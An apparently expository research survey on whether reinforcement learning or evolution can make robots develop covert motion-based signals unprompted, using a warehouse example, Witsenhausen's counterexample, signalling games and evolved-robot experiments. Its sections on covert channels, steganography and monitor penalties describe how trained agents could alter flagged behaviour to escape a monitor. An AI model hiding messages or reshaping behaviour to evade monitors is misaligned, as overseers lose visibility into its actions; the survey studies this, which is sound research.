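# Whether Training Can Lead Robots to Hide Signals in Their Movements Without Being Told To

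## What it would mean for a robot to signal covertly without instruction

Robots that share a workplace can inform one another by the way they move. In covert motor encoding, a movement carries a message that its receiver can use, but an outsider watching the same movement cannot read the message or does not notice it. Engineers can build such a code on purpose, but it is less clear whether ordinary training can produce one that nobody asked for. The relevant research comes from biology, control theory, evolutionary robotics and machine learning, which do not always use "signal" and "communication" to mean the same thing.

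Suppose two robots, A and B, carry goods in a warehouse while a ceiling camera records them. A can see into an aisle that B cannot, and a fallen pallet sometimes blocks that aisle. A has to go around a pillar on its way. Left and right take the same time and energy, so A's own delivery gives it no reason to prefer either. B sees A pass, then chooses between the aisle and a longer route. After training, A goes left when the aisle is blocked and right when it is clear, and B takes the longer route whenever A has gone left, although nobody wrote these rules. The footage alone does not show which kind of signaling, if any, this is.

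### How such a habit could arise

A's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does, here camera images into wheel speeds. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns this rule by trial and error. It tries movements, a formula called the reward scores them, and the training program adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make higher-scoring movements more likely. This push towards higher scores is called optimisation pressure. It favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that does so by changing what another robot does.

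In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn at once. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), each robot chooses its moves from its own local observations, and the whole team receives one shared reward based on deliveries. Under a reward like that, A gains when B avoids a dead end, even if A's only contribution was which side of a pillar it passed. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which robots have access to shared or global information while they learn, then rely on local observations once they are at work. The system in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) trains with a central critic, a network that estimates the team's prospects from every group's data. It discards the critic after training, but by then the team's score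 has already shaped each robot's habits.

In evolutionary selection, the experimenter scores a population of controllers, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, ran this process for 25,000 generations on 40 populations, each of 1,000 pairs of simulated robots. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller instead of copying the better ones, but with both methods one has to ask what the score counts.

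### From cue to signal

A's habit might be an accident. A can do its task equally well on either side of the pillar, so nothing in that task corrects a chance link in its policy between what it sees in the aisle and how it steers. In that case, the side A takes is a cue, which is movement that others can learn something from even though nothing shaped it to have that effect. Logging many trips and finding that the side depends on the state of the aisle is enough to establish a cue.

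Mutual information puts a number on that dependence. It is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells about another:

I(aisle; side) = H(aisle) − H(aisle | side)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and the last term is the uncertainty about the aisle that remains once B has seen which side A took. If the pallet blocks half of all trips, B gains one bit when A's side always matches and about 0.53 bits when it matches on nine trips in ten. If the pallet is there on only one trip in ten, even a perfect code gives B just 0.47 bits on average, because B could have guessed "clear" and usually been right. A choice among M options carries at most log₂ M bits, so one choice between left and right carries at most one.

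A signal is movement that training or selection has shaped because of how a receiver responds to it. The idea comes from the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, whose definition Reboul (2015) cites in *Why language really is not a communication system*. They define a signal as an animal's act or bodily feature that changes how others behave, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because receivers have evolved to respond to it. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, counts a behaviour as a signal only if it evolved to affect the receiver and the receiver's response evolved to be affected. A predator's height is only a cue, since it did not evolve for its effect on prey. Smit classes a push as coercion because it moves its target without any adaptation on the target's side.

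So a correlation between pillar and pallet is not enough. B must also act on the side A takes, and B's response must have shaped A's habit. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested for both requirements in simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that had to find a patch of food they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could emit a one-bit pulse whose direction its partner sensed. The signal was a pulse rather than a movement, but the same tests would work just as well at the pillar. In one evolved pair, the robots emitted pulses during 96% of their time on the food and 1% of their time off it. The pair's success depended on these signals, since they spent 58.8% of each episode on the food with the pulses working, 46.0% with the pulses off, and 35.3% when the pulses arrived from random directions.

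Switching a signal off can give misleading results, though. Another pair emitted almost constantly, and its score fell from 0.600 to 0.103 without the pulses. Montes-Gonzalez warns that the receiver may have come to rely on a steady input, so losing it could upset the controller even if the pulses carried no message. The scrambled version avoids that problem because the pulses still arrive and only their direction is false, yet the score still dropped to 0.203. The equivalent in the warehouse would be to show B a mirrored view of A's pass while leaving the aisle as it is.

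Explaining how the habit arose requires a different comparison. Montes-Gonzalez gave a pair of robots a compass that pointed to the food, and over the generations the pulses died out completely. This was only one run, compared with three without the compass, but the result is what one would expect if the signal had persisted because the receiver needed it. An engineer could likewise retrain A and B with B able to see into the aisle. If A still reliably turned left to mark blockages, B's response would be a poor explanation of the habit.

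Bernard and colleagues tracked how evolving robots came to use a cue in movement. Their robots lived on a ring with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the two robots could communicate only when both were in the nest. The experimenters had supplied a signal of variable strength, but the evolved senders hardly varied it. The information was instead in when the signal first reached the receiver and how long the two robots were in the nest together, which depended on how they moved. When Bernard and colleagues shifted the onset of the signal, performance fell in 38 of the 40 populations. During evolution, the senders' timing began to vary with the location of the food before the receivers' success rose above the maximum possible without communication, on average 1.4 generations later. The score counted only the receiver's time at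 the food, so from then on selection could favour one kind of timing over another only through how the receiver responded to it.

Whether signalling emerges seems to depend a good deal on how the agents already behave. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, gave simulated foragers lights and the ability to move, but no initial tendency to use either. Communication would have helped them find food, but it did not emerge in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations. It did emerge when the foragers began with one half of the exchange, either lighting up on food or moving towards lights.

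### Why intent does not come into it

None of this requires A to want B to know anything. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) note in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* that standard definitions of implicit communication depend on intent, because they separate deliberate messages from information that behaviour merely gives away. Applying such a definition to machines requires first ascribing human-like mental states to them. In their study of simulated pursuers chasing a faster evader, they avoid this problem by using "implicit signal" for whatever teammates can gather from an agent's physical position. This is broader than the biologists' sense of "signal", since a position can inform a teammate whether or not anything shaped it to do so.

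A 2001 experiment suggests that a signal needs very little machinery. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn evolved pairs of simulated robots that had only wheels and short-range proximity sensors. Partners shared a score for travelling 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing contact. In the run that Quinn analysed, the robot that first turned to face its partner moved in close and rocked back and forth. The partner then reversed away and the first robot followed. Reversing had evolved first, as a way out of a deadlock between two robots that kept avoiding each other, and the approach that triggers it evolved later. With the unused parts removed, the controller had four neurons and used two sensors. Quinn traced the signal and response through those connections, and nothing in them amounts to a plan to inform the partner.

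### What makes a signal covert

An outsider is anyone who sees the movement but is not the receiver it was shaped for, such as the person reviewing the warehouse footage. That person may notice that A sometimes goes left without knowing what that means, or may never suspect that the side A takes means anything.

These two kinds of failure can occur separately in practice. In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) deliberately built messages into the small random variations of a robot's actions, so that an auditor with a secret key can recover them from video. Without the key, an observer should decode them no better than chance. They claim to hide the messages' content but not their presence. They contrast their method with legible motion, in which a robot bends its path so that anyone watching can tell where it is heading. Hiding a message inside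 something that looks ordinary is called steganography, a term now also used for text written by language models.

A code can also be unreadable without any secret key. The philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender sees the state of the world, a receiver sees only the sender's signal, and both gain when the receiver acts correctly. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) explains that a stable convention can emerge from reward for coordination alone, and that the convention is arbitrary. "Left for blocked" works as well as "right for blocked", and chance events in training decide between them. The result is a private convention, a code that partners settled on while training together and that strangers cannot read, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Researchers can expose one by comparing self-play, in which A works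 with the partner it trained with, and cross-play, in which A works with a partner from a separate training run. A stranger with its own pillar code would have even odds of holding the opposite one, in which case it would drive into every blocked aisle.

A camera operator might be able to read a signal that another robot fails to read in cross-play. For example, someone with the footage and a log of fallen pallets could break the pillar code by tabulating one against the other. Anyone claiming that a signal is covert therefore has to specify who it is hidden from and what information that person has. Someone with the same view as the receiver also has to make a fair attempt to decode it, and even then, one inspector's failure is only weak evidence that a better-equipped inspector would fail.

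### Why anyone would look for this

Operators may have reasons to keep robots off the network. When Google DeepMind released a model that runs on the robot itself, Parada (2026) explained in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many applications have to work without internet connectivity. Recordings of an offline robot can still leave the site, however. According to Stapp (2026) in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, industrial buyers increasingly face contracts that determine whether vendors may train shared models on a site's operational data, and once the data is in such a model, there is no straightforward way to measure or remove one site's contribution. In principle, the receiver could therefore be a model elsewhere that learns from the footage, though A's movement would then be only a cue unless that model's response affected A's training.

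Computer security has long had a term for something similar, the *covert channel*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an "unintended or unauthorized" channel that lets two cooperating entities pass information against a system's security policy while staying within their access rights. A and B also stay within their rights, since A is allowed to choose a side and B is allowed to look.

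A learned code is hard for an inspector to find because it has no documentation. In the scheme of Chang and colleagues, the auditor has the key and knows the message length, the alphabet size and where each symbol begins. An inspector who doesn't know of any code would have to test every feature of A's movement (side, speed, pauses, turning angle) against every fact that A might know.

### Three grades of "without instruction"

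Studies differ in how much the experimenter did to produce the signal. In the weakest sense, "without instruction" means that no engineer programmed a signal such as "left means blocked". The reward may still include a bonus whenever B correctly guesses the state of the aisle from A's movement. A stricter sense requires that the reward contain no term for signalling. As Montes-Gonzalez points out, a bonus for emitting a signal makes the signal part of the objective, so it is hard to tell whether the task would have produced the signal without the bonus.

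The remaining grade concerns hiding when the reward contains no term for concealment, such as a penalty each time an observer guesses the aisle correctly. Engineers can introduce such a term unintentionally by using a monitor, a system that inspects behaviour or text for something unwanted. If the monitor's verdict lowers the reward, A can recover the loss by giving up the suspicious movement or by changing it until the monitor no longer flags it. If the verdict only goes into a report, it puts no pressure on A unless engineers later use those reports to choose which policy to keep.

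The conditions on signalling and on concealment are independent of each other, as some versions of the warehouse show.

| How A and B came by the pillar code | Told to signal? | Reward term for signalling? | Reward term for concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer programs it | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Training rewards deliveries and B's correct guesses | No | Yes | No |
| Training rewards deliveries and penalises paths that a monitor flags | No | No | Yes |
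| Training rewards deliveries only | No | No | No |

The keyed messages of Chang and colleagues belong in the top row, and the robots of Montes-Gonzalez and of Quinn belong in the bottom row. Montes-Gonzalez built in an emitter and left its use open, whereas Quinn's robots could signal only with their bodies. Both experiments are evidence about signals that nobody requested, but not about whether such signals would stay hidden, because neither tested whether an outsider could read them.

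## Why the best solution to a task can include a signal nobody specified

Training that rewards only deliveries can still produce a signal if signalling is part of the most efficient way to do the job. The standard demonstration is a control theory problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. The problem involves only two decisions and makes no mention of communication, yet the best solutions found so far use a physical position as a code.

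### Witsenhausen's counterexample

An object starts at a random position x0 on a line. The position follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x0 exactly and moves the object to x1, at a cost of k² times the square of the distance. The second controller sees only y = x1 + v, where v is sensor noise with standard deviation 1, and has to choose a number u as close to x1 as possible. The two controllers share one cost, averaged over many rounds (E stands for the average):

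J = k²·E[(x1 − x0)²] + E[(x1 − u)²]

When a single controller remembers everything it has seen, problems of this type have a linear solution, in which the best action is the observation multiplied by a fixed number. Witsenhausen's problem is a counterexample showing that the best solution need not be linear when two controllers have different observations.

The usual test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5, which makes k²σ² equal to 1. Suppose first that the rule is linear, so that x1 = t·x0 for some number t. The movement then costs (1 − t)². The position x1 has variance 25t², and the best guess at a bell-curve quantity of variance V through unit noise leaves an average squared error of V/(V + 1). So

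J(t) = (1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1)

Leaving the object alone (t = 1) gives J = 25/26, or 0.9615, and moving it all the way to zero gives J = 1. Setting the slope of J to zero gives two minima where t² + 0.04 = t, at roughly t = 0.958 and t = 0.042. At both, the second term simplifies to t, so J = (1 − t)² + t = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, derive this in closed form. The best linear rule therefore lowers J by only 0.16% compared with leaving the object alone.

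Now let the first controller move the object to +5 if x0 is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average of |x0| is σ√(2/π), about 3.99, so the movement costs

k²(σ² − 2σ·σ√(2/π) + σ²) = k²σ²(2 − 2√(2/π)) ≈ 0.404

The second controller only has to tell +5 from −5. Noise pushes the reading past zero about three times in ten million, which adds roughly 0.00002 to the cost. The total cost is less than half that of the best linear rule.

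Moving the object to ±3.99 instead of ±5 does better still. It lowers the movement penalty to k²σ²(1 − 2/π), or 0.363, though the second controller misreads the position slightly more often. Adding more positions helps further because the object has less far to go, but the positions are also closer together, so the second controller confuses them more often. *Embodied Communication* (Shao, 2026) treats the same trade-off as a design problem. An agent deliberately puts an object in one of several places for a radio base station to sense, and the number of usable places depends on what the agent can reach and what the station can tell apart.

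An optimiser can find steps like these without being told to look for them. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, alternately improved each controller's rule while holding the other fixed, without assuming any shape for either rule. They began with k = 3, where movement is penalised so heavily that the object stays almost where it was, and lowered k in stages to 0.2. Steps appeared once k reached 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest cost, 0.16692, came from a staircase with four slightly sloping steps for positive x0, mirrored for negative x0. Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning approaches to the Witsenhausen counterexample from a view of potential games*, had earlier set a record of 0.16708 with a learning procedure from game theory. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional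 Objectives*, reached 0.166897, very close to the best controller then known.

Moving the object to ±5 meets the definition of a signal because optimisation shaped the movement through the second controller's response. One could say that the first controller merely puts the object somewhere easy to see, since the second needs to know x1, not x0. But the first controller moves the object only because of what the second can and cannot observe. If the second also knew x0, the first could leave the object alone and the second could work out x1 exactly, for a total cost of zero.

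In this problem, a signal that carries more information isn't necessarily more useful. If the object is left alone, y carries ½ log₂ 26, or about 2.35 bits, about x0, compared with about one bit under the two-position rule. The two-position rule is the better solution even though it loses more than half of the information about the starting point, and what remains is enough for the second controller to do its job almost perfectly.

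The result holds across a range of settings. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly where linear rules stop being best. If σ is at most half the noise, a linear rule is always best. At σ = 5, their formula puts the boundary at k ≈ 1.98, and for any smaller k every optimal first rule is nonlinear. They also proved that below the boundary no optimal first rule belongs to the "tame" functions, a broad class that includes everything definable by polynomial equations and inequalities, which helps explain why researchers have had to search numerically. The gain can be tiny, though. Lu and Li's searches improved on the best linear rule at only 39 of the 106 settings they tried below the boundary, and they note that such searches may miss gains confined to rare, extreme starting positions.

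Signalling becomes more delicate as the chain of controllers gets longer. Zhu and Başar added a third controller, so the middle one must read a position and rewrite it for the next in a single move. Among linear rules at k = 0.2, sharing the work between the first two controllers was best only when the variance of x0 was between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, the middle controller did almost nothing in the best linear solution they found.

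The signal is not hidden, because an outsider with a sensor as good as the second controller's would misread the two-position code just as rarely. The outsider would not need to know the rule, since a few hundred readings would cluster around +5 and −5. Anyone who knew how movement is penalized could also predict which position stands for positive x0. The opposite code, which sends positive x0 to −5, would incur a penalty of k²σ²(2 + 2√(2/π)), about 3.6, or nine times as much. No such prediction is possible at the pillar in the warehouse, where left and right are penalized equally.

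### Agreeing on a code when either would do

Lewis's signalling game isolates the case where sending a signal neither helps nor hurts by itself. Its smallest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, with a different act right for each state. The sender's rule assigns a signal to each state and the receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal, so each has four possible rules. Of the sixteen combinations, two always produce the right act, two never do, and the other twelve do so half the time. The two that always succeed are the perfect codes that *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) sets out, and they differ only in which signal stands for which state.

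Lewis assumed that players reach a convention by reasoning from common knowledge, where each knows the situation, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A warehouse robot probably can't reason this way. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses players that only repeat what has worked. Each player's memory is a set of urns containing balls, with a different colour for each choice. In the pillar example, robot A has one urn for "blocked" and one for "clear", each with a ball for left and a ball for right. Robot B has an urn for each side, with a ball for the detour and a ball for the aisle. Both robots draw at random from the relevant urn and put the ball back. After a win, each adds another ball of the colour it drew to that urn.

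At first they win half the time. Suppose the first win comes when the aisle is blocked, A goes left and B takes the detour. A's "blocked" urn now holds two balls for left and one for right, and B's "left" urn holds two for the detour and one for the aisle. The chance of winning the next round rises from 50% to 37/72, or about 51.4%. This small advantage makes the players more likely to repeat the same combination, and each repeat increases the advantage. Argiento and colleagues proved that the players coordinate optimally in the long run, even though the game has other equilibria where they might have got stuck.

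That guarantee does not extend to larger games. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studied the same urns with any number of equally likely states and signals. The expected payoff still rises on average and converges, but it can converge below the maximum. Suppose the aisle may contain a pallet, a spill or nothing, each calling for a different response from B, and A can pass left, pass right or pause. A might learn to go left for both pallets and spills, and to use right and pausing interchangeably for a clear aisle. B then has to guess whenever A goes left, and the pair succeeds two times in three. If A tries pausing for a spill, B treats the aisle as clear, the round fails and no ball is added. Hu and colleagues proved that learners get stuck in configurations like this with positive probability. They ruled out stable resting points in which the same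 linked group of states and signals contains both a signal shared by several states and a state with several signals.

So a code that emerges from training may be only partly informative, and an inspector should not expect each signal to have a single clear meaning. Zubek and colleagues distinguish two meanings that an outside observer can estimate for any signal: how probable each state is given the signal, and how probable each response is. In the stuck warehouse code, the first meaning of "left" is that a pallet and a spill are equally likely. The second may be whatever mix of responses B has settled into.

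In Lewis's game both players want the same thing, as they do under a shared team reward, but robots from two different companies might not. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver does not and would prefer a somewhat different response from the one the receiver would choose. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The more the two sides' preferences differ, the less informative the signalling can be.

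Suppose A knows exactly how long the aisle will stay blocked, while B knows only that every time between 0 and 60 minutes is equally likely. B wants to stay away for exactly as long as the aisle is blocked. A wants B to stay away six minutes longer, so that A has the aisle to itself. Each side's loss is the squared difference between B's wait and that side's ideal. If B believed exact reports, A would always gain by adding six minutes, so exact reports cannot remain credible. A can still credibly report whether the time is under or over 18 minutes. B responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 9 or 39 minutes. When the true figure is 18, A would like B to wait 24 minutes, which is halfway between those two responses. A therefore prefers the 9-minute wait when the true figure is below 18 and the 39-minute wait when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport.

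In general, if A wants b extra minutes, each interval must be 4b longer than the one before. With b at six minutes, there is room for two intervals, 18 and 42 minutes long. With b at 15 minutes or more, there is room for only one, which covers everything and so conveys nothing. The result applies to players who have already worked out each other's strategies, and to signals that carry no penalty for sending. It doesn't explain how learning robots would arrive at such strategies, but it suggests that movement codes are less of a worry between rivals than within a fleet that shares one score.

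When agents' interests only partly overlap, learning can also find codes that analysts have left out. *Maynard Smith revisited* applied multi-agent reinforcement learning to the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one player decides whether to give up a resource to another who may need it. The strategy that emerged was to donate only if there was no signal, an option that earlier studies had often excluded. The equivalent at the pillar would be a robot that sends its message by passing in the ordinary way.

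### What a movement signal needs

Adding numbers to the warehouse example shows what is needed for A's choice of side to become a signal. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle on half of all trips. The detour adds 20 seconds to B's trip, and driving into a blocked aisle and backing out adds 40. If B has no information about the aisle, either choice adds 20 seconds on average. If B can always tell whether the aisle is blocked, the average falls to 10, because B takes the detour only when it has to.

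Let α be how much more often A goes left when the aisle is blocked than when it is clear, and let β be how much more often B takes the detour after seeing A go left than after seeing it go right. Both lie between −1 and 1. On a blocked trip, choosing the detour saves 20 seconds, and on a clear trip it wastes 20. What counts is therefore how much more often B takes the detour on blocked trips than on clear ones, which is αβ. Half the trips are of each kind, so

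B's average loss = 20 − 10αβ seconds

A perfect code has α and β both at 1 or both at −1, and it saves ten seconds a trip. Training can produce one only if A has useful private information, B responds to A's movement, A gets credit for the result, the movement has enough room to vary without hurting the task, and no easier, open channel already carries that information.

Private information is useful only if it would change what B does. Suppose backing out of a blocked aisle took 15 seconds rather than 40. B should then always try the aisle, since even the worst case beats the detour. A's choice of side could still carry a full bit about the pallet, but that bit would not improve B's decision, so training would not reward A for preserving it. The same is true if B can see into the aisle for itself.

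The β in the formula is B's response. For β to be nonzero, B must see A pass early enough to choose a route, and B's policy must be able to depend on what it saw. If B follows a fixed timetable, β = 0 whatever A does, and the side A takes is at most a cue.

The ten seconds that B saves must also count towards whatever adjusts A's policy. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes evolution, learning and choice as processes in which the consequences of behaviour feed back and reshape the rules behind it, for both sender and receiver. If A's reward covers only A's own deliveries, B's savings don't feed back to A, and only B learns. A shared team reward provides that feedback, though the gain can be hard to detect. If the team's score varies by 100 seconds from trip to trip for unrelated reasons, it takes about 800 trips with the code and 800 without before a ten-second gain is twice its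 standard error. If the score pools a hundred times as many robots with independent delays, the variation grows tenfold and it takes about 80,000 trips of each kind.

Slack is the freedom to move differently without losing reward. At the pillar, A can always go left, always go right, go left only when the aisle is blocked, or go right only when it is blocked. While B ignores A, all four rules earn the same reward. Now suppose B leans slightly towards the detour after seeing A go left, with β = 0.2. B still loses 20 seconds under either constant rule, but loses 18 under "left when blocked" and 22 under "right when blocked". The choice between those last two rules now changes the score by four seconds, although A's own journey is the same as before.

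A code can be worthwhile even if the movements it uses are not otherwise equally good. If going right takes e seconds longer, a full code uses that side on half the trips and adds an average of e/2 seconds per trip, so it saves time overall as long as e is below 20. Witsenhausen's first controller has no free moves. Its movement incurs a penalty of 0.404 in the two-position solution, which is worthwhile because the alternative's penalty is 0.96. Unequal travel times do make the code less arbitrary, however. Suppose the pallet is there on only one trip in ten. A full code then saves B an average of two seconds per trip. Using the slower side for "blocked" saves time overall if e is below 20 seconds, but using it for "clear" does so only if e is below about 2.2. An outsider who knew the timings could often guess which side meant what.

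If B already learns about the aisle through an open channel such as a radio link, the signal in A's movement has no value. In Witsenhausen's problem, a perfect report of x0 would beat the best position code known if it added less than about 0.167 per round to the total being minimized. At the pillar, where signaling by movement adds no penalty, the radio would have no such advantage, and which code develops could depend on which one B learns to use first. Once B relies fully on one, the other adds nothing. If one radio message in five fails to arrive, though, the side A takes still saves two seconds a trip on average. A choice of side carries one bit, which is enough here. How much more a real robot's movement can carry depends on its sensors and joints.

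### How a signal gets started

A signal and a response to it are useful only together. In the formula for B's loss, a small increase in α saves 10β seconds per unit of change, and a small increase in β saves 10α. If both are zero, neither robot gains anything by changing alone, even though changing together would save ten seconds a trip. According to *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, communication can work only if a population agrees on both how signals are produced and how they are interpreted.

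Silence can also be stable for rational players. Lecture slides from Columbia University state Crawford and Sobel's theorem that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to some maximum. With one interval, the sender conveys nothing, and this equilibrium exists even when the players' interests are close enough to support a detailed code.

With trial-and-error learning and real slack, the robots can leave the silent state more easily. Suppose each robot changes its habit in proportion to what the change would save. Then α + β grows while α − β shrinks, so the sign of the initial sum decides the code. If A starts with α = 0.10 and B with β = −0.04, the sum is positive, so B's bias reverses and they end up with "left for blocked". An untrained neural network will almost never start with both at exactly zero. The urns also leave the silent state easily, because every option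 starts with a ball and the first lucky round makes one code more likely.

Getting started may still take a very long time. If α is only 0.01, B would save just a tenth of a second a trip even if it relied fully on A's movement. With the 100-second variation assumed earlier, detecting that saving by comparing averages would take about eight million trips of each kind. If α is already 0.1, it would take 80,000.

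A signal can develop sooner if it builds on a habit that exists for some other reason. A robot that sees a pallet may brake because its own safety rules require it, which gives B a strong cue to learn from before anyone has gained by signalling. The receiver's half of the code can also come first, as it did with Quinn's reversing robots. In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller already has to track the object's position, which the first controller can use to signal. When Kron and colleagues started with a heavy penalty on movement, the object's position was informative because the first controller barely moved it, and the steps developed from there as the penalty fell. Zubek and colleagues describe a related route, template transfer, in which adaptations from one signalling game carry over to another. A fleet trained first on a task that rewards robots for watching one another might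 therefore start a second task with the receiver's half of a code in place.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips's foragers may have stayed silent because they began with neither half and so had no such head start. Even a small difference in time between the two routes can also prevent a signal from developing. If going right at the pillar takes one second longer, A may learn early on to always go left. B then never sees A go right and cannot learn what it could mean. A would gain by going right on clear trips only if B, before any training, already happened to favour the aisle after a right-hand pass, with β above 0.05. Otherwise the pair carries on without a signal, although the full code would save nine and a half seconds a trip.

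## Movement signals when only the task is rewarded

Movement signals sometimes develop when only the task is rewarded, but they are often hard to tell from cues, which inform a partner but did not develop because of the partner's response. Scrambling what the partner sees can show that it uses the movement, but few experiments have directly tested whether the partner's response also shaped the movement. Evidence for that more often comes from how the behaviour evolved, or from the lack of any other use for it.

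### Evolved robots that settled who would lead

Quinn's two robots had to travel together with no preset way of deciding which would lead. They were simulated Kheperas, round robots 5.5 centimetres across with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors. The sensors reach just under 5 centimetres and measure distance imprecisely. Neither robot can sense which way the other is facing, because both are round. If one simply drives off, the other loses track of it.

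The robots' shared score grew whenever the midpoint between them got further from the start than before, and each collision took off an eleventh. The score had no term for leading, following or communicating.

Quinn evolved 30 populations of 180 controllers for 2,000 generations, testing each controller with many partners and from 45 starting positions. In 27 of the populations, pairs came to score consistently above 0.975 out of 1, with one robot leading and the other following. The robots in each successful population ended up all alike and able to take either role, so something in the encounter, rather than inheritance, had to determine which one led.

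In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, the order of two sensor readings determines which robot approaches and which reverses. Both robots start turning counter-clockwise, and the sensor by the left wheel is normally the first to detect the partner. If the partner is close enough to saturate this sensor for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses and so becomes the leader. If the partner is further away, the robot keeps turning until a front sensor detects it, then drives forward. That brings the robot close enough to saturate the sensor of a partner that is still turning.

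Quinn argues that this is a signal, citing the wiring and the fact that reversing evolved before the approach that triggers it. Reversing appeared around generation 110. The earliest robots had simply driven in straight lines, and reversing worked because the partner still tended to drive forward and so followed. The final routine took more than a thousand further generations to evolve.

In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated the task with a deliberately different robot, which had ten narrow distance sensors and chose its moves using five if-then rules instead of a neural network. Much the same routine appeared. One robot stepped back and forth until its partner had lined up, and then the two moved off together. Arranz and colleagues were less sure that this counted as signalling, and called it "at best a borderline case of true signalling".

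They have this doubt because biologists expect a movement that becomes a signal to grow more exaggerated over the generations as sender and receiver adapt to it, a process called ritualization. In the repeat experiment, the routine stayed essentially the same after it first appeared. Arranz and colleagues compare it to a driver who collects a passenger by circling the block. If the passenger learns to come out when the car goes by, the two are coordinated, but the driver has not signalled, as he would have by honking three times.

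Arranz and colleagues tried to encourage ritualization by adding noise to the sensors and by giving the robots one or two bits of memory, which would also give them an internal state to communicate about. Memory raised the scores. In some of these runs the robots took two steps forward and two back instead of one each way, but there was no general trend, and the runs where this happened did not have the highest scores. The researchers suspect that the robots have little to communicate in this task, since they always start within range of each other, have nothing else to sense and always have the same goal.

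The disagreement is partly about definitions. If a signal only has to be shaped by the receiver's response, then Quinn's history of the behaviour is good evidence that the approach is a signal, since it developed after the reversal and as a result of it, but that history covers only a single run. Neither study tried the more direct test of evolving the robots again with partners that could not respond to being approached.

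Quinn, Smith and colleagues later studied teamwork and role allocation in real robots in *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2002). De Greeff and Nolfi (2010) studied explicit and implicit signals together, in robots selected for how well they coordinated. Their abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, reports that the robots came to produce different signals for useful regularities and to react appropriately to both explicit and implicit signals. Grupen and colleagues took their broad sense of "implicit signal" from De Greeff and Nolfi. An appropriate reaction to an implicit signal shows that it is a cue, but not necessarily that it is a signal in the stricter sense.

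### When movement beats a purpose-built channel

Experiments by Bernard and colleagues with evolved foragers suggest that robots may develop movement codes even when they have a dedicated communication channel. The senders conveyed the food's location through the timing of their visits to the nest, not through the adjustable signal that the experimenters had supplied. When the experimenters made the signal's strength the same wherever the food was, performance hardly changed (0.471 compared with 0.472). When they made senders stay in the nest after arriving, so that the length of the visit no longer depended on the food, performance fell in 21 of the 40 populations.

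They then evolved new populations in which the sender had to move at a constant speed in one direction, so the timing of its visits could no longer vary with the food's location. All 40 populations came to use signal strength instead. These populations ended up performing better, at 0.510, but the populations free to use timing had been 42 times as fast to exceed the best score possible without communication. A sender returns sooner from a nearby feeding site, so its arrival time indicated the food's location as soon as it had evolved to return from the food. Signal strength was not related to the food's location at first.

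None of the populations that used timing switched to signal strength, even though signal strength worked better. Bernard and colleagues think this is because changing either half of a working code lowers performance at first. Warehouse robots with radios could get stuck in the same way if their movements became informative before their radio messages did.

Robots may also solve a task well without signaling. Montes-Gonzalez evolved three pairs of food-seeking robots with the same type of neural network. One pair pulsed when on the food. In another, one robot pulsed almost constantly away from the food and only intermittently on it, which gave its partner a signal to steer by. In the third, each robot searched on its own and did not signal. The pairs' scores did not differ significantly, and all three kept both robots on the food 44% to 49% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from a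 good score whether a team signals, and two teams with the same training may differ in whether they do.

Such codes may not work in new surroundings. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) moved a signalling pair from a flat simulation to a three-dimensional one with realistic physics. One robot reached the food in only one of 30 trials, and its partner never did, even after the experimenters added explicit directions to the signal. The paper suggests that the physical context had carried part of the message, because being near a partner and receiving its pulse were closely correlated in the flat simulation. That is plausible, but the robots could also have failed because their controllers couldn't cope with unfamiliar physics, regardless of what the signals meant.

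### Pursuers that see one another

Grupen and colleagues studied learning agents that had no channel for messages. Three simulated pursuers chase an evader on a square whose opposite edges join up, so the evader can't get trapped in a corner. Each pursuer sees the position and heading of every agent. At each step it chooses only a new heading, because all the pursuers move at the same fixed speed. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it towards the widest gap between the pursuers and gives more weight to nearby pursuers.

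The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. A capture on the 100th step therefore gives a total reward of about 40, and one on the 300th about 20. The reward has no term for staying in formation or for influencing a teammate, and each pursuer learns separately.

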